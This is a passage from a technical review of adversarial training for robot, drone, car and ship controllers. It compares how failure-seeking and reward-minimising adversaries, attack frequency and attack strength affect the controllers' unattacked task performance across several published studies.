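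$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi,\phi')\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\phi')\ge\delta,$$

where $\psi$ holds the generator's settings, $\phi'$ is the altered traffic scenario and $\delta$ is a minimum acceptable score. The scenario should be bad for the current controller $\pi$, but at least one controller $\pi'$ has to be able to handle it.

Nobody can try every possible controller, so Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert with perfect perception that knows how the other vehicles will move. They run it in each altered scenario and call the scenario solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of its route. They then pair solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same starting situation and adjust the generator to make the solvable path more likely. If every path is unsolvable, they prefer paths that let the expert get further.

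The expert's knowledge of the future is a weakness of the filter. Suppose another car swerves without warning. The expert can slow down two seconds early, but an ordinary controller has no reason to, so the filter could pass a crash that the controller had no fair chance of avoiding. The filter can also reject a scenario that a driver more skilful than the expert would have survived.

With data from real traffic, the full method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines and reduced collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic. The method also selects scenarios by predicting how likely the current controller is to succeed, so these gains can't be attributed to the avoidability filter alone.

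### Comparing the controller with a better one

Mei and colleagues' constraint separates solvable scenarios from unsolvable ones but doesn't rank the solvable ones by how much a better controller would help. An adversary could instead maximise regret, the gap between a better controller $\pi^*$ and the current one in the same scenario:

$$\text{regret}(\phi)=J(\pi^*,\phi)-J(\pi,\phi).$$

For a failure-seeking adversary, the natural definition of regret is the current controller's chance of falling minus the better controller's chance. If the current controller in the opening example always stands stiffly and the better one steps, the last column of that table is the regret. The adversary would score 50 points at 80 N and nothing at 400 N, so it would have no reason to use overwhelming force.

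Regret works only with a good comparison controller, which may not exist. If the comparison controller also falls at 80 N because it never learned to step, the regret is zero, and the adversary earns no reward for a push that a robot could survive. The engineer could train the comparison controller on the same attacks, but that would require running a second learner throughout.

On a walking robot, replaying a recorded attack would also make the comparison controller look better than it is. The adversary timed its pushes to one robot's steps, and a robot that moves differently may survive only because the pushes come at harmless moments. For a fair comparison, the adversary has to react to each controller's movements in real time.

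## How much task performance does the controller lose?

Training against an adversary can cut a controller's nominal performance (how well it does its task when not under attack) by more than half, but it can also leave it unchanged or even improve it. Much of the difference seems to come from the task. In some tasks, the controller can stay safe under attack only by accepting less reward all the time, while in others it only has to act differently once something has gone wrong.

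### An early warning from a robot that follows people

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argued that adversarial training gives robot controllers new kinds of error. They defined three:

- A transient error is a wrong output for one sensor reading when the outputs for nearly identical readings are right.
- A systematic error affects every reading, like a constant bias in the steering.
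- A conditional error affects one group of readings, such as those taken near obstacles, while the average error elsewhere stays small.

They trained a network $f_\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(y_i,f_\theta(x_i))+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\max_{x\in D_j}\mathcal{L}(z_j,f_\theta(x)).$$

The first part is the average error on $n$ recorded examples. The second is the worst error in each safety domain, averaged over $k$ domains. Each domain is a set of readings $D_j$ for which the engineer has specified an acceptable answer $z_j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second part matters. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case where each domain is a small neighbourhood around a recorded example.

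Lechner and colleagues prove that such a network makes smaller errors on average inside the domains than outside them. Training stops only when the worst error inside every domain is at most $\delta$, and they assume the error on ordinary examples is at least $\delta$. But the proof compares two regions of the same network, so it doesn't show that the errors outside the domains are larger than they would be after ordinary training. The evidence for a loss in nominal performance therefore comes mostly from their experiment.

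The experiment used a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network read hand gestures from a camera to switch the robot's following mode on and off. Another turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. Both networks learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. The second network's safety rule was never to drive forward when something was within 20 cm.

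| When the rule applies | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Any one beam under 20 cm | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| The same, over a wider range of other readings | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a rule completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks were immune to this attack. The two with milder rules both failed to get around some boxes and down a narrow hallway. They failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered, which fits the definition of a conditional error.

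For the gesture network, the adversary could change each colour value in the image by one or two steps on a scale of 256. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.4% without adversarial training to 92.8% with one-step training and 71.9% with two-step training. Over seven scenarios, the robot misread two gestures without adversarial training, two with one-step training and 18 with two-step training.

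The worst of these results may reflect failed training more than an unavoidable loss of performance. The researchers retrained only the last few layers of the gesture network. At two steps, it classified 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing among three classes. The strictest steering network got little more than half of its training examples right. The milder settings are more informative, and their losses ranged from no extra misread gestures to three failed scenarios out of seven. Lechner and colleagues report only a pass or a fail for each steering scenario, so this is weak evidence for a claim about robot learning in general.

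### From a small gain to a loss of more than half

Later experiments with reinforcement learning give very different answers. The table also includes the 2017 study by Pinto and colleagues, whose adversary minimised reward.

| Study | What the adversary seeks | When it acts in training | Comparison controller | Result with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | low reward | every step | no adversary | reward from 1% lower to 8% higher |
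| Shi and colleagues | falls | 5% probability | same controller before hardening | speed error from 0.006 m/s lower to 0.008 m/s higher |
| *Keep on Going* | falls and low task value | steps it selects | domain randomisation | speed error 0.06 m/s lower |
| Müller and colleagues | broken traffic rules | encounters found by a search | random encounters | ships reaching their goal fell from 75% to 44–47% |
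| Liu and colleagues | safety violations | every step | no adversary | reward 10% to 56% lower |

Shi and colleagues measured the competition-winning ANYmal controller on four terrains. Hardening raised the average speed error by 0.002 m/s on flat ground, 0.006 on random stones and 0.008 on stairs, and lowered it by 0.006 on rough ground. The largest change is under 2% of a 0.5 m/s command. Average joint torque rose by 0.42 Nm on flat ground and 0.26 on stairs, and fell by 0.26 on stones and 1.76 on rough ground.

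These changes look negligible, but Shi and colleagues don't report how much the figures vary between training runs. They also measured only command tracking and torque, so the controller could have lost top speed or agility without these measurements showing it.

In *Keep on Going*, the hardened humanoid controller had an average speed error of 0.19 m/s in undisturbed simulation, compared with 0.25 m/s for the controller trained with domain randomisation. Its turning error was also lower, at 0.22 rad/s compared with 0.29 rad/s. Random disturbances raised its speed error to 0.21 m/s, still below the randomised controller's error without disturbances. On the real robot, its error in following a dance was 32% lower than the randomised controller's, but the randomised controller lost its balance partway through, which may have inflated its average error.

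The comparison leaves out the controller trained without disturbances. Domain randomisation can itself reduce nominal performance, so the hardened controller could beat the randomised one and still be worse than the undisturbed one. The hardened controller also started from a pre-trained one, and the additional training could hide a loss in task performance.

The losses are largest for Liu and colleagues' cars, drones and simulated ants. The percentages below come from comparing each controller's reward when it is not under attack with that of a controller trained without an adversary.

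| Task | Random errors in training | Cost-maximising adversary | Reward-maximising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | −1% | −10% | −11% |
| Ant-Run | −1% | −12% | −15% |
| Drone-Run | −1% | −24% | −35% |
| Ant-Circle | −25% | −35% | −34% |
| Car-Circle | −4% | −40% | −39% |
| Drone-Circle | +3% | −56% | −49% |

Some of the loss may come from unreliable training. In Drone-Run, the controller trained against the reward-maximising adversary averaged 226 with a standard deviation of 74, while the undefended drone averaged 346 with a standard deviation of less than 3. A few poor training runs could have pulled the first average down.

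### How often the adversary attacks

The share of attacked training differs a lot between these studies, and there is a simple reason why it should matter. Suppose a fraction $q$ of training takes place under attack. A change in behaviour that gains $g$ under attack but loses $l$ without one is worthwhile for the controller if

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,l.$$

When the adversary is present in 5% of training, a change to the controller is worthwhile only if the gain under attack is more than 19 times the loss in normal performance. At 100%, the loss has no weight because the controller never trains without the adversary. Training therefore strongly favoured keeping the normal gait in Shi and colleagues' controller, but in Liu and colleagues' controllers it protected normal performance only to the extent that skills learned under attack carried over.

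*Keep on Going* provides the most direct evidence. In tests without disturbances, controllers trained against constant attacks did worse than those trained against selective attacks with the same perturbation limits, and even worse than those trained by domain randomisation. But the selective adversary also timed its attacks better, so its controllers may not have done better only because they were attacked less.

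Constant attacks don't always cause a loss. Pinto and colleagues' adversary acted at every step, and their best controllers lost about 1% at most. Liu and colleagues' random errors were also present throughout training, and the loss was 4% or less in five of the six tasks.

Starting from a pre-trained controller doesn't explain the pattern either. Pinto and colleagues trained from scratch with almost no loss in task performance, while the constantly attacked humanoid started from a pre-trained controller and got worse. Fine-tuning may help a controller keep skills it already has, but none of these studies compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for the same controller.

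### How strong the attacks are

Within a single study, training against stronger attacks does reduce task performance more. The humanoids in *Keep on Going* lost more nominal performance as the perturbation limits rose, and the gesture network lost more accuracy at two steps than at one. Lee and Lee's double pendulum results are consistent with this. With no push, the controller trained against an adversary penalized for using force performed far better than the one trained against an unpenalized adversary.

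Attack strength is hard to compare between studies. A 15 N force on a foot and a 0.05 error in a car's observations have no common unit. Even among Liu and colleagues' robots, the same numerical error can affect a drone and a car quite differently. The cars faced errors twice as large as the drones did, but the drones lost more reward in both tasks.

The kind of attack probably matters as well as its size. A walking controller can sense a push, so it can walk normally until one arrives and then take a recovery step. But a controller can't always detect a false reading. If a car's sensor reads 1.4 m/s, the true speed might be 1.3 or 1.5 m/s, and the controller has to choose one action that is acceptable at both speeds. That caution lowers its performance even when no one is attacking. This fits the small losses Pinto and colleagues reported with an adversary that applied forces, and the larger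 losses Liu and colleagues reported with adversaries that falsified observations.

Shi and colleagues' adversary also falsified observations, but training against it had little effect on nominal performance. Their ANYmal controller had a memory of recent steps, which may help it detect an orientation estimate that doesn't fit the robot's movement. The errors in the observations were also small, and most of the training had no adversary.

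### When a safety margin costs reward

Liu and colleagues' results isolate the task's effect fairly well. With the same error limit and training method, each robot lost 1.4 to 4 times as large a share of its reward in Circle as in Run. Episodes were longer in Circle, and the drones and ants also trained for more epochs there, but the cars trained for 100 epochs in both tasks and their loss still rose from 10% in Run to 40% in Circle.

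In both tasks, the robot gets the most reward by operating at a safety limit. Suppose a car's reward is proportional to its speed, the limit is 1.5 m/s, and an adversary can falsify the speed reading by up to 0.15 m/s. To stay within the limit under every possible error, the car has to aim for 1.35 m/s, so it loses 10% of its reward even when the readings are correct. Better training can't recover this loss unless the car can estimate its speed another way.

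In Car-Run, the undefended car earned a reward of 561. The car hardened against the cost-maximising adversary earned 506 without an attack. When the adversary attacked, its reward rose to 553 because the attack made it go faster, which used up most of its safety margin but caused almost no violations. In Drone-Circle, the same kind of attack raised the hardened drone's reward from 310 to 394, while its average cost stayed below 1.

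A margin can cost more in Circle, where the reward drops quickly as the robot moves away from the target circle. For a robot going round at radius $\rho$ inside a target circle of radius $R$, at speed $v$, the reward is

$$\frac{\rho\,v}{1+R-\rho}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $R=7$ and the safe zone allows a radius of 6. At the edge of the zone, the reward is $6v/2=3v$. If the robot leaves a margin of 0.5, the reward is $5.5v/2.5=2.2v$, so an 8% smaller radius reduces the reward by 27%. In the Run task, by contrast, driving 8% slower reduces the reward by about 8%.

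The margin doesn't explain the whole loss. In Car-Circle, the hardened car earned 270 without an attack and 264 and 248 under the two attacks, so the adversaries couldn't turn its caution into extra reward. Part of its 40% loss may come from caution it didn't need.

A walking robot with a moderate speed command faces less of this conflict. Staying upright lets ANYmal keep collecting reward, and 0.5 m/s is not a limit it has to approach carefully. The conflict would return if the engineer asked for the highest possible speed, because a faster gait usually leaves less room to recover.

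### Paying for the limit and paying for robustness

A controller that has to obey a speed limit earns less than one that can ignore it, even if nobody ever attacks. This is a price of safety, but it isn't a price of adversarial training. Let $J_{\text{free}}$ be the unattacked reward of the best controller with no limit, $J_{\text{safe}}$ that of the best controller that obeys the limit when nobody attacks, and $J_{\text{robust}}$ that of the best controller that also obeys it under attack. The total loss splits into two parts:

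$$J_{\text{free}}-J_{\text{robust}}=\underbrace{(J_{\text{free}}-J_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{price of the limit}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{safe}}-J_{\text{robust}})}_{\text{price of robustness}}.$$

Liu and colleagues' undefended controllers had already trained with a cost limit, so the losses in their table come from adding robustness. They don't report a controller trained without the limit. But under the reward-maximising attack, the undefended car sped almost constantly and earned a reward of 625, so a car with no limit could earn at least that much. If the trained cars are close to the best possible, the limit lowers reward by at least 64 points and robustness lowers it by another 55.

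Lechner and colleagues' steering experiment combines the performance lost to following a safety rule with the performance lost to guaranteeing it. The network that completed all seven scenarios had no safety rule, while the others had both a rule and a guarantee that it held for every reading in the domain. A network that had learned the rule from ordinary examples, without the guarantee, would have shown how much of the loss came from each.

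The maritime study has a similar problem. The adversarially trained ships reached their goal around 30 percentage points less often, but they also followed the give-way rule about 12 percentage points more often in random encounters. Some may have missed their goal because they lost time obeying a rule that they used to break. That can't easily account for the whole drop, so the ships probably also became too cautious.

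The percentage also depends on how cautious the comparison controller was to begin with. Liu and colleagues repeated the car experiments with FOCOPS, another training method that enforces a cost limit. These are the unattacked rewards in Car-Circle:

| Training method | No adversary | Cost-maximising adversary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a cost limit | 447 | 270 | 40% |
| FOCOPS | 304 | 269 | 12% |

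The hardened cars earned almost the same reward. The percentage loss is much smaller with FOCOPS because its undefended car earned less. The undefended FOCOPS car also had no violations when it wasn't attacked, compared with 1.3 per episode for the PPO car. Against the reward-maximising adversary, the FOCOPS car lost no measurable reward, earning 306. An engineer comparing two hardening methods should look at the final reward as well as the percentage lost.

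### Which objective costs more?

None of these studies compares the nominal loss from a failure-seeking adversary with the loss from a reward-minimising one at the same attack strength. Comparing Pinto and colleagues' 1% with Liu and colleagues' 56% can't show which kind of adversary causes the larger loss, because the robots, tasks and types of attack all differ.

The closest comparison again comes from Liu and colleagues, who tried their penalty for changed actions with three attacks under the same error limit. The action-changing attack is an imperfect substitute for a reward-minimising adversary. The table shows the change in reward without an attack. "Failed" means the controller earned less than 30% of the undefended controller's reward.

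| Task | Action-changing attack | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | −5% | −2% | −2% |
| Drone-Run | −2% | −36% | failed |
| Ant-Run | −0.5% | −45% | failed |
| Car-Circle | −2% | −2% | −6% |
| Drone-Circle | −15% | −32% | −52% |
| Ant-Circle | +6% | failed | failed |

The cost-maximising attack led to a larger loss than the action-changing one for every drone and ant, but not for the cars. However, Liu and colleagues trace the failures to the penalty, which trains the controller to respond to a false observation as it would to the true one. When the false observation resembles a more rewarding state, the controller learns to behave in that state as it does in the less rewarding one, and stops exploring the states where it could get more reward. Under ordinary adversarial training, which has no such penalty, the cost-maximising adversary did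 not make any task fail. So this table mostly shows that the penalty works badly with those two attacks.

A proper comparison would also have to count safety violations without an attack, because reward alone could be misleading. For the car with the 1.5 m/s limit, a reward-minimising adversary would add 0.15 m/s to its speed reading so that it slows down. If the adversary attacks in every episode, the car can learn to correct for this by holding its reading at 1.65 m/s, which keeps its true speed at 1.5 m/s. Once the attacks stop, the reading is accurate and the car drives at 1.65 m/s, constantly over the limit. It would earn 10% more reward than the undefended car, whereas the car trained against a failure-seeking adversary earns 10% less.
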